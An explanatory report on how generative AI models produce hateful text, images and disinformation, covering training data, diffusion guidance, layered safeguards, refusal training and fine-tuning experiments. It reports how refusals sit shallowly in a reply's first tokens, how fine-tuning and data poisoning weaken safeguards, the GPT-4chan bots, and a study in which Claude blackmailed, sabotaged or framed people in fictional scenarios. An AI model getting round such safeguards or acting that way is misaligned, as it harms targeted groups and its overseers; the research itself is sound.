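# How generative AI models come to produce hateful text, images and disinformation

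## What counts as hateful output, and how models produce text and images

Generative AI models are computer programs that learn patterns from huge collections of text, pictures, video or sound and produce new material of the same kind on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write text, and systems such as Stable Diffusion create pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Some of their output attacks people for their religion, race, origin, sex or a similar trait, or spreads falsehoods about them. Developers try to prevent this with safeguards, which range from cleaning the training data to blocking a finished picture.

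### Hateful output and hateful disinformation

Hateful output is model-generated text, images, audio or video that demeans, threatens or spreads hostile stereotypes about people because of a group they belong to. This is close to the working definition of hate speech in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, which covers cartoons, memes, gestures and symbols as well as words. The UN definition excludes attacks on states, public officials, religious leaders and tenets of faith, so it covers mocking believers but not mocking their doctrine. The definition has no legal force, and international human rights law contains no universal definition of hate speech.

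Hateful disinformation is a falsehood that someone spreads to turn people against a group, such as denial of the Holocaust or an invented crime blamed on immigrants. The United Nations distinguishes disinformation, which people spread to deceive and do harm, from misinformation, which people spread believing it is true. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model's output. In 2024 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, warned that models invent Holocaust events when they lack information, and that they could learn answers from denial websites, as Euronews (2024) reported. A model can produce such a falsehood for a pupil who asked an honest question, and the falsehood becomes disinformation when somebody uses it to deceive.

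Hate speech and disinformation partly overlap. *A Conceptual Analysis of the Overlaps and Differences* (Wardle, 2024), a study commissioned by the UN, lists Holocaust denial under both. Holocaust denial is a false claim about history, and it targets Jews. A slur belongs only under hate speech because it makes no factual claim. A false story spread about a journalist because of the journalist's job is disinformation, but it need not be hateful. A fact-checker can rebut Holocaust denial but not a slur, while a filter that looks for offensive words will catch many slurs but may miss a denial written in polite academic prose. Coded language (words, numbers or symbols that insiders read as hateful and others read as harmless) is even harder for such a filter to catch.

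Whether text or an image counts as hateful often depends on context. A museum display and a propaganda poster can show the same swastika, but only the poster promotes what it stands for. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) told their image raters that documenting a hate incident differs from promoting one. Even with written guidelines, the raters agreed less about hate speech (0.61) than about violence (0.85), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. All eight raters had the same cultural background, so a more mixed panel might well have agreed less.

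OpenAI met the same problem when it set its rules for images in March 2025. Its head of model behaviour explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that a complete ban on hate symbols would also block educational and cultural uses, so the company chose to work on distinguishing those uses from misuse. Hateful pictures that contain no hate symbol are at least as hard to handle. In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) studied pictures in which cartoon animals represent human groups. The setting, clothing and props convey the insult, which remains when an artist or a model replaces the people with cats.

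Testers define hateful output differently because the definition depends heavily on judgement. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has a hazard category for hate that covers demeaning speech, emotional harm, forced exclusion and encouragement of violence. The AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards* gives a short version of this definition that does not mention group membership. MLCommons wrote the taxonomy mainly for text. A rate of hateful output measured under one definition does not apply under another.

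### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

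Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and the bar means "given". The text so far includes the user's request and the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot before any user writes to it). Changing either one shifts the probabilities of every token that follows.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across huge collections of text, including hateful text if nobody removed it. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests. It makes a sentence such as "I can't help with that" the most likely continuation of a hateful request. The model still generates the refusal token by token, based on probabilities, so it may decline a request once and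 comply on the next try. Chu and colleagues sent each of their test items to every image system three times, which gives a steadier estimate than a single try.

### How a diffusion model draws

Most image generators of recent years are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, set out the method that made such models follow instructions closely. During training, the program takes a picture $\mathbf{x}$ and mixes it with random noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$:

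$$\mathbf{z}_\lambda = \alpha_\lambda \mathbf{x} + \sigma_\lambda \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

The numbers $\alpha_\lambda$ and $\sigma_\lambda$ set how much picture and how much noise go into the mixture $\mathbf{z}_\lambda$. The balance between them is measured by $\lambda$, and at a high $\lambda$ the mixture is a nearly clean picture. A neural network receives the mixture and a description of the picture, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of that prediction. The program omits the description for a randomly chosen share of the examples, so that a single network learns to predict noise with and without it.

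To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step the network predicts the noise in the current image, the program uses that prediction to estimate the clean picture underneath, and it moves part of the way there. The image models that Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested take 28 to 50 such steps by default. Guidance enters at every step, in the prediction that the program uses:

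$$\hat{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}} = \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_{\mathbf{c}} + w\,(\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_{\mathbf{c}} - \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_{\varnothing})$$

- $\mathbf{c}$ is the condition, meaning whatever the picture should show.
- $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_{\mathbf{c}}$ is the noise that the network predicts in the current noisy image when it has the condition.
- $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_{\varnothing}$ is its prediction for the same image without the condition.
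- $w$ is the guidance strength, which the operator or user chooses.
- $\hat{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}$ is the combined prediction that the program acts on.

Ho and Salimans used class labels, such as a breed of dog, for $\mathbf{c}$. In a text-to-image model, $\mathbf{c}$ is the prompt after a text encoder has turned it into a list of numbers. OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL·E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the method, according to *Generative Models* (2026).

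For example, suppose the network predicts a noise value of 0.5 for one pixel without the prompt and 0.7 with it. At $w = 0$, the program uses the prediction with the prompt, 0.7. At $w = 6.5$, it uses $0.7 + 6.5 \times (0.7 - 0.5) = 2.0$. Guidance therefore increases the difference the prompt makes from 0.2 to 1.5.

Software often uses an equivalent form of this rule, given in *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025). The program starts from the prediction without the prompt and adds $s$ times the gap between that and the prediction with the prompt, where $s = 1 + w$. At $s = 0$ it ignores the prompt, and above 1 it exaggerates the prompt's effect. The Stable Diffusion models and derivatives that Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested use values of 5.0 to 7.5 by default, so they normally exaggerate the effect strongly.

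Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves quality but reduces variety, because it favours pictures that are easy to recognise as examples of $\mathbf{c}$. They did not study stereotypes, but if the captions in a training set link a group to a caricature, strong guidance would probably favour the caricature over rarer and more varied portrayals.

The formula has no term for whether a request is acceptable, so it pulls the image toward $\mathbf{c}$ whatever $\mathbf{c}$ describes. A plain diffusion model can only output a picture, so it cannot decline a request in words as a language model can. This is true even of Imagen, which takes its text encoder from a large language model, because the encoder only converts the prompt into numbers and does not write replies. Safeguards therefore have to be built into the model's training or into checks around it. In training, developers can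 filter the pictures or fine-tune the model so that it draws certain things badly or not at all.

They can also intervene while the model is generating an image. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a tool built for sexual imagery, which relied on a separate program to detect it. When that program flagged a picture, the system ran the prompt again and steered the denoising away from whatever had triggered the flag.

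DALL·E 3 also brought a language model into the process. From October 2023, ChatGPT users described the picture they wanted to GPT-4, which wrote the detailed prompt for the image model and could refuse to write one. In March 2025, OpenAI built image generation into its GPT-4o model. *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports how much refusals by the chat model add to the other safeguards, based on thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get round them. Checks on requests and results alone kept 95.5% of outcomes within policy, and adding refusals raised this to 97.1%. The share of permitted requests that the system wrongly refused also rose, from 5.9% to 14.4%.

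### One request and the safeguards in its way

Suppose a user asks a hosted service, one that runs on the company's own computers, for a poster that portrays a religious minority as a menace. The developer applied the first safeguard months earlier by filtering the training data. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI removed images of some hate symbols along with graphic sexual and violent material. Broad filters for sexual content had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, so OpenAI loosened those and added narrower ones, including one for hateful imagery. A developer can filter out most pictures of a symbol, but this poster needs only people, clothes and a street, which no usable training set could leave out.

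Next, the request goes to a language model trained to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a current system in which a language model checks each request against the company's policy before the image model receives anything, and refuses if it finds a violation.

The system prompt acts at the same stage, since the language model reads it before the user's words, and it can affect images as well as text. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt for DALL·E 3 so that vague requests would produce more varied people. Its score for how well the rewritten prompts matched the intended behaviour rose from 60.8 to 64.0. The scale means little in itself, but OpenAI got the gain without retraining the image model. An operator could also make the images worse by changing the system prompt, again without retraining.

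If the request gets this far, a separate program checks it. DALL·E 3 used lists of blocked words and a detector, a program that classifies text or images as hateful or not. ChatGPT Images 2.5 uses a model trained to reason about intent from the text and any picture the user has uploaded. Checks on wording can miss requests because harmless words can describe a forbidden picture. OpenAI's testers found this problem in early versions of DALL·E 3, and the company concluded that one layer of checks was not enough. The last safeguard therefore examines the finished image, and the user never sees an image that fails.

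All of this assumes that users reach the model through a company. Anyone can download, run and alter the learned parameters of an open-weight model, and most of the chain is absent when people run one on their own computers.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | On a home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | In the learned parameters | Remains, though fine-tuning can put back what the filter removed |
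| Refusal training | In the learned parameters | Remains until further fine-tuning weakens it |
| System prompt | On the operator's servers | Gone; the user writes the instructions |
| Check on the request | In a separate program | Gone, unless the user installs one |
| Check on the result | In a separate program | Sometimes comes with the download; the user can switch it off |

The safeguards that remain without a company's filter vary widely from model to model. Giakoumoglou and colleagues asked five open-weight language models to write harmful image descriptions and scored the text with an automatic toxicity detector. Phi-4's average toxicity score was 0.14%, which is consistent with frequent refusals, while Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407's was 63%. Both ran without a company's filter, so the difference lies in the models themselves. A plain diffusion model doesn't refuse requests, so when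 it runs on a home computer, its only limits are what its training data and fine-tuning make it unable to draw.

### Three routes, and how researchers study them

Hateful output comes about in three ways. A user may ask for it, openly or in disguise. A model may have learned it in training and repeat a stereotype or a denialist claim in response to a neutral request. Or the operator may have configured the system in a way that makes it more likely. For example, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025 after changes to its instructions. These causes often combine. A user's hateful request is more likely to succeed if the training data contained plenty of similar material and the operator has told the model to be provocative.

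Researchers need different kinds of study to separate these causes. In training experiments, they change one factor, such as the share of toxic text in the data, and compare the resulting models. These experiments give the best evidence about cause, but they usually use models much smaller than the commercial ones.

Outsiders can audit a finished model by sending it a fixed set of requests and scoring the outputs. The score depends heavily on what they tested. The OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* entry explains that this MLCommons benchmark accepts either a bare model or a complete system with filters. A low score for the complete system reveals little about the model inside it. Failures are also hard to interpret. When an image service returned no picture, Chu and colleagues did not count this as a refusal, partly because their tally included follow-up requests that they never sent after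 a first one had failed. The choice of requests matters just as much. OpenAI writes deliberately difficult prompts for its own tests and warns that the resulting rates do not measure how often such prompts arrive in normal use.

A case report reconstructs a single public failure. Case reports are the main source on how operators configure their models, because outsiders can seldom see a company's system prompt until something goes wrong. They depend on what the company chooses to disclose. Some researchers collect hateful AI content already in circulation. This shows what people make and share, but a picture on a social network rarely comes with a record of the model or prompt that produced it. Studies of filters measure how much hateful material a filter catches and how much harmless material it blocks by mistake.

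## Experiments on pretraining data and refusal training

Researchers run training experiments to test how hateful text in the pretraining data affects a model and how far later training can correct those effects. Most of these experiments measure toxicity, a broader and cruder category than hate, because automatic detectors can score it across millions of sentences.

### Hateful material in the training data

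Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had five language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, continue each first half 25 times. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, scored every continuation from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. Depending on the model, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries was 44% to 60% for harmless openings and 82% to 90% for toxic ones. These models had no refusal training, so the results reflect pretraining alone.

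The risk of a toxic reply on any single try is lower than the even odds over 25 tries might suggest. If every opening carried the same risk, a toxic rate of 2.7% per try would give a 50% chance of at least one toxic reply in 25 tries, since $1 - 0.973^{25} \approx 0.5$.

Perspective defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion, so ordinary swearing can count as toxic. Such detectors also tend to overrate the toxicity of harmless text that mentions a minority or uses African American English. On 100 outputs from GPT-2, Perspective's ratings matched the researchers' judgement 80% of the time.

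The obvious source of the toxic text is the training data. Gehman and colleagues scored the web pages in GPT-2's training set and found 4.3% of them toxic, although OpenAI had already excluded a list of offensive forums. Users of WhiteRights, a forum Reddit has banned, had shared at least 4,000 of the pages.

To test whether such pages cause the behaviour, the researchers trained GPT-2 further on selected web text. Training on non-toxic pages cut the chance of toxic text from a harmless opening from 48% to 23%, while training on toxic pages raised it to 77%. Blocking a list of slurs and swearwords lowered it only from 48% to 43%. The choice of training text therefore changes what the model writes, but further training on non-toxic pages did not fully remove the effects of earlier training.

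Image datasets can contain hate in both the pictures and their captions. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, examined captions in LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, two public collections of about 400 million and 2.3 billion captioned web images. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on data from the LAION family. A text detector flagged 0.298% of sampled captions from LAION-400M and 0.344% from LAION-2B-en. Across all of LAION-2B-en, that rate would amount to about eight million image-caption pairs.

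The researchers concluded that hateful content grows worse with scale. Their comparison supports this only weakly, because it covers just two datasets. The LAION team also relaxed its rule for how well a caption must match its picture when it built the larger dataset, which may have let in worse material.

Their finding about safeguards is stronger. LAION scored each pair's safety from the picture alone. Among the pairs that passed the recommended cut-off, 0.24% still had captions that were probably hateful, including sexually violent text about women beside inoffensive pictures. If a developer filters only the pictures, a model can still learn to link ordinary-looking people with abusive words.

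In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), the same group found that classifiers trained on the larger LAION dataset labelled Black faces as criminal more often than those trained on the smaller one. Classifiers only match pictures to labels, so this is indirect evidence about image generators.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model) on differently selected text. Models trained without the most toxic documents wrote less toxic text, but they were worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas. When the researchers instead removed low-quality text, meaning text unlike sources such as Wikipedia and books, the models performed better but wrote more toxic text. One reason may be that books were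 both the most readable and the most toxic source in the data.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether this trade-off changes when developers later correct the model's behaviour. They suspected that a model trained on plenty of toxic text forms a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which would be easier to suppress.

Inside a network, a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. A network usually has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and pushing the activations away from one concept disturbs others. Li and colleagues call the worst such overlap the entanglement of a feature:

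$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a vector of length 1, so the product $v_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. An entanglement of 0 means a program can push along $v_i$ without affecting any other feature. An entanglement of 1 means another feature lies on the same line. The formula uses the absolute value because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones.

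With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, and $N$ larger than $M$, geometry sets a floor under the largest entanglement, called the Welch bound:

$$\max_i \mathcal{E}_i \geq \sqrt{\frac{N - M}{(N-1)M}}$$

The researchers first trained tiny networks with 4 dimensions on 12 features, which came from three sources of artificial sequences with four sequences each:

$$\sqrt{\frac{12 - 4}{(12-1) \times 4}} = \sqrt{\frac{8}{44}} \approx 0.43$$

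A network could reach this floor only by spreading its directions perfectly evenly. The real networks came out at about 0.8. When the researchers made one source rare, its features were more entangled than those of the other sources, and the gap closed as they restored its data. By analogy, a model that learns from carefully cleaned text would have a concept of toxicity that overlaps with innocent ones.

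The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The researchers trained every version on the same amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They trained two models on each mixture, from different random starting points. The mixtures ranged from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens.

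Versions with more 4chan text were better at recognising toxicity. Simple classifiers fitted to the activations of the 25% version were on average about one percentage point more accurate than those fitted to the clean version, and a few parts of the network were especially informative. The versions with 4chan text also wrote more toxic text, but this reversed with steering, in which a program shifts the activations in 30 selected parts of the network away from toxicity while the model writes.

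The table compares the clean version with the one that had 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 100 on two sets of 3,000 prompts, one from RealToxicityPrompts and one from ToxiGen, whose toxic prompts target 13 demographic groups. The last column shows how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better. Preference training fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

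| Correction | Training data | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | Clean | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 10% 4chan | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | Clean | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% 4chan | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
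| Medium steering | Clean | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium steering | 10% 4chan | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | Clean | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong steering | 10% 4chan | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Preference training | Clean | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 10% 4chan | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Strong steering makes the model much worse at predicting text. A loss of 3.23 is equivalent to choosing among about 25 equally likely next tokens, compared with 14 before steering. A fairer comparison is between versions with a similar loss, such as the 10% version under medium steering (2.85) and the clean version under strong steering (2.88). The 10% version was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

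The evidence from preference training is more convincing, because the 4chan text lowered toxicity on both tests with almost no downside. It improved the results of ordinary fine-tuning on general instructions by only about two points. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the pretraining data, and it rose again at higher proportions.

Developers have good reasons not to copy the recipe. A billion parameters and 26 billion tokens are tiny by current standards, and two runs per mixture give little idea of how much results vary by chance. The versions with 4chan text also saw more text overall, which may explain part of a small gain in general knowledge. All the toxic material came from one forum, which differs from ordinary web pages in style as well as hostility. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right proportion of toxic text by experiment.

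### The dispute over filtering

People who want to keep some hateful text in the training data argue mainly that it helps a model recognize hate. A chatbot trained without examples of a coded insult will probably repeat it when asked. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on slang from two extremist forums, the white-supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. At judging whether a word belonged to a group's vocabulary, the best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, scored 64.4% for Stormfront and 80.0% for Incels. The score combines recall, the share of true cases that a detector catches, with the share of its flags that are correct.

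De Kock and colleagues argue that removing toxic text before training could limit a model's grasp of such language. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing filtered and unfiltered models. Their other results suggest ways around the problem. Llama 3.3 defined Incels slang correctly 90.3% of the time when given ten example posts, compared with 44.7% with no context. Further training on forum posts also made a separate, smaller classifier better at detecting radical content. A developer could therefore leave hateful text out of a generative model's training data and still use it to train a classifier.

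The argument for filtering pretraining data is that users may find it harder to undo than safeguards a developer adds later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject. But the same researchers found no consistent gain in resistance in another team's models, which had been trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text.

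They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that only a few documents contain. Toxicity is a tendency, and a model needs no special facts to insult people, so if they are right, filtering would do little to prevent crude abuse. The detailed claims of Holocaust deniers and the meanings of coded language look more like knowledge. Filtering might suppress those, but it might also leave the model unable to recognise them, and none of these experiments tested either effect.

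This tradeoff also depends on who runs the finished model. A company that hosts its own model can steer it at every reply, so it might accept one that is more toxic at first but easier to correct. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the steering out, and in Olmo-1B's case would then have a more toxic model than the one trained on clean data.

### What refusal training changes inside a model

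Refusal training usually starts with examples. The developer pairs harmful requests with good refusals, and the model learns to predict the refusals just as it learned to predict web text. Preference training usually follows. In one version, the developer trains a separate program to score replies and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the model's own replies. A simpler version, direct preference optimization (DPO), works straight from pairs of replies and minimises this quantity:

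$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_+$ the preferred reply and $y_-$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the original model gave to it.
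- $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets.

The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely than it was under the original model and the rejected reply becomes less likely. This comparison with the original model encourages small adjustments during training.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model, less toxic. They trained it on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and its average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative openings fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model learned to continue sentences politely, which is simpler than refusing a request, but developers use the same algorithm to train refusals.

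The researchers had already located parts of the network that, when active, make toxic words more likely. DPO changed those parts, and nearly everything else in the network, only very slightly. Together, these tiny changes shifted the network's activations so that the toxic parts became active less often, though they remained in place.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on four models with up to eight billion parameters and corrected part of this account. Reduced activity in the toxic parts of the network explained only 2.5% to 24% of the improvement. The rest came from small shifts in activity throughout the network. Roughly half of these shifts increased toxicity and half reduced it, but the net effect was a reduction. The parameters again barely changed, so Lee and colleagues' main point still holds, and it helps to explain why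 a little further fine-tuning can undo refusals.

### Refusals in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B chat models with their original versions and found a second weakness: safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of a reply.

This shortcut is easy to learn because an apology tends to lead into a refusal, even in a model that has had no safety training. The original Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests, but to 16.4% or fewer when the researchers began its reply with a refusal phrase. People who write example replies for training almost never start to help with something harmful and then stop, so the model has little to learn stopping from. Reinforcement learning does little to correct this, because a model that already opens with an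 apology rarely produces a bad reply that can be penalised.

Later research finds that the weakness persists but that developers can reduce it. Qi and colleagues trained models on replies that begin with harmful text and then turn into refusals, which extended the effect of safety training further into the reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO across three models, and the effect was still strong between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes safety training in current models as concentrated at the start of a reply, and proposes having the model explicitly assess the request before it answers.

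*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier studies found refusals concentrated in a small part of the network as well as in the opening words of a response. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that such results come from selected models, and that finding the parts responsible for some refusals does not prove that safety as a whole is just a filter on top of the model.

### Whether refusals carry over to new cases

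Developers cannot write an example for every hateful request, so models must also refuse requests that were not in their training. Some of the most detailed recent evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, although the study tested other kinds of misbehaviour and not hateful output. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 into fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

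They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in scenarios very similar to the tests. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example replies also included reasoning about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, did at least as well, although it was quite unlike the tests. It also led to better behaviour on a broader automated audit.

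In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's detailed description of the values and behaviour it wants from the model) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were trained on different documents beforehand.

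An experiment with hateful requests would be needed to find out whether the same pattern holds for hate. If it does, a model that has only learned to refuse crude slurs could still draw an insulting animal caricature or write a politely worded pseudo-history, and training examples that explain why such material does harm might help more than a longer list of refusals.

The researchers think the original failures occurred because a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining wherever its safety training has gaps. This also matters for the dispute over filtering. If they are right, pretraining data would affect hateful output most when requests are unusual, because refusal examples are most likely to miss those requests.

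### From small models to deployed systems

Outsiders cannot repeat these training experiments on a commercial chatbot. They would need the training data, and as Longpre and colleagues point out, many leading developers do not document how they select it.

An effect found in a small model is more likely to keep its direction than its magnitude in a large one. Toxic parts of the kind Lee and colleagues identified in GPT-2 medium accounted for about 24% of the improvement in that model but only 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, according to Yang and colleagues. An account based on GPT-2 medium alone would have greatly overstated their role. To learn whether 4chan text helps or harms a current model, a developer would need to repeat Li and colleagues' comparison at several model sizes and see whether the benefit grows or shrinks.

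The tasks also differ, since many of these experiments had a model finish a sentence, whereas a deployed chatbot answers requests. The chatbot has also had extensive safety training and runs with a system prompt and often filters. A toxicity score from a steered Olmo-1B therefore doesn't estimate how often such a chatbot produces hateful output, which has to be measured by testing the finished system.

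## Experiments on fine-tuning

Few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model, but many people can fine-tune one. This further training can lead to hateful output in three ways. Someone may train a model on hateful text so that it writes more of it. A developer may accidentally weaken a model's refusals while training it on ordinary data. There may also be what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as faulty computer code, starts to behave badly in many other areas.

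### Why fine-tuning is cheap

A language model keeps most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. A cheaper method, the low-rank adapter, leaves the original matrix $W$ alone and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning then trains $4{,}096^2$ numbers, or about 16.8 million. At rank 8, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The adapter therefore trains $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 8 = 65{,}536$ numbers, which is 1/256 as many. The rank also limits how varied the correction can be, so at rank 8 it can shift the matrix's output along only eight directions.

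Most of the saving is in memory. During training, a computer stores several extra values for each number it adjusts. It needs none of these for the frozen matrix, which it can also keep in compressed form. At two bytes per number, the finished adapter takes up about 130 kilobytes, compared with 34 megabytes for the full matrix, so people can easily share adapters online, as they do with altered image models.

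Companies also sell fine-tuning for models whose parameters they keep private. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 to train GPT-4o-mini on 14,624 examples and $37.95 to train it on the same number of longer examples.

### Training on hateful text

The best-known model of this kind is GPT-4chan. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned the language model GPT-J on more than 134.5 million posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, as The Next Web reported. He then used the model to run bots that posted on the same board. They wrote about 30,000 posts in a few days, according to *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022). The board received about 150,000 posts a day, so over three days the bots would have written roughly one post in fifteen. Its users took a few days to work out which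 posters were bots.

Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) describes the GPT-4chan bots' racial slurs and their part in antisemitic threads, but doesn't report how often they produced hateful text. To measure the effect of fine-tuning, a researcher would have to give GPT-J and GPT-4chan the same prompts and compare how often each produced hateful text.

Kilcher tested GPT-4chan on standard benchmarks. The Gradient reported that it slightly outperformed other language models on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model picks the most truthful answer. According to Fortune (2022), Kilcher announced that training on 4chan made a model more truthful, but admitted that flaws in the benchmark might explain the result. TruthfulQA's questions cover popular misconceptions. A model trained on posts by people who reject conventional views might avoid those misconceptions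 and still repeat conspiracy theories, so the score is not evidence that GPT-4chan spread less hateful disinformation.

More than 1,000 people had downloaded the model by the time Hugging Face, which hosted it, cut off access. Fortune reported that Kilcher challenged his critics to name a concrete instance of harm. He had logged the bots' exchanges with 4chan users and offered the data to researchers. Researchers could use those logs to study how people replied, but not to determine how the board would have developed without the bots.

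Evidence is weaker still for altered versions of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released only to approved researchers. Someone posted a download link for it on 4chan in early 2023. In *‘RedPilled AI’*, Siegel (2023) collected screenshots in which altered versions expressed antisemitic conspiracy theories, but could not establish what training, if any, their makers had used. Screenshots are not enough to determine this, because standing instructions alone can produce similar text, as with Gab's chatbot Arya. People also choose which screenshots to post, so the screenshots can't be used to estimate how often the models wrote such things.

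Recent studies of extremist text offer sound measurements, but not of how fine-tuning changes what a model writes. De Kock and colleagues trained classifiers on forum posts to detect extremist language. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, searched Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text, and concluded that it probably includes hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist content or hate speech. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, showed that poisoned training data can make the image generator Stable Diffusion v2 produce a hateful meme in response to a harmless request, such as one for a photo of a cat.

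Gehman and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 is still the clearest measurement for text. The model became much more likely to write toxic text after further training on toxic web pages. There is little doubt that a model trained on hateful text writes more of it, but it is much less certain how much more a current chatbot would write and how far its earlier refusal training would limit this.

### Losing safeguards by accident

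Fraser and colleagues tested how fine-tuning a chatbot to answer everyday questions, with no hateful examples in the data, affects two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They used Dolly and Alpaca, two public collections of general questions and answers, in versions without safety-related questions. They trained each model on each collection five times, changing only the random seed, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data.

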